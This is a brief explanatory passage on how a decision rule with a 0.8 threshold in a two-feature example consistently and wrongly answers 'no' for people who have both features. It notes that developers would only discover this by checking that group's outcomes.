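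A decision can be wrong even when every run makes it. In the two-feature example with a threshold of 0.8, every run wrongly answers "no" for people with both features, and developers would discover this only by checking that group's outcomes.
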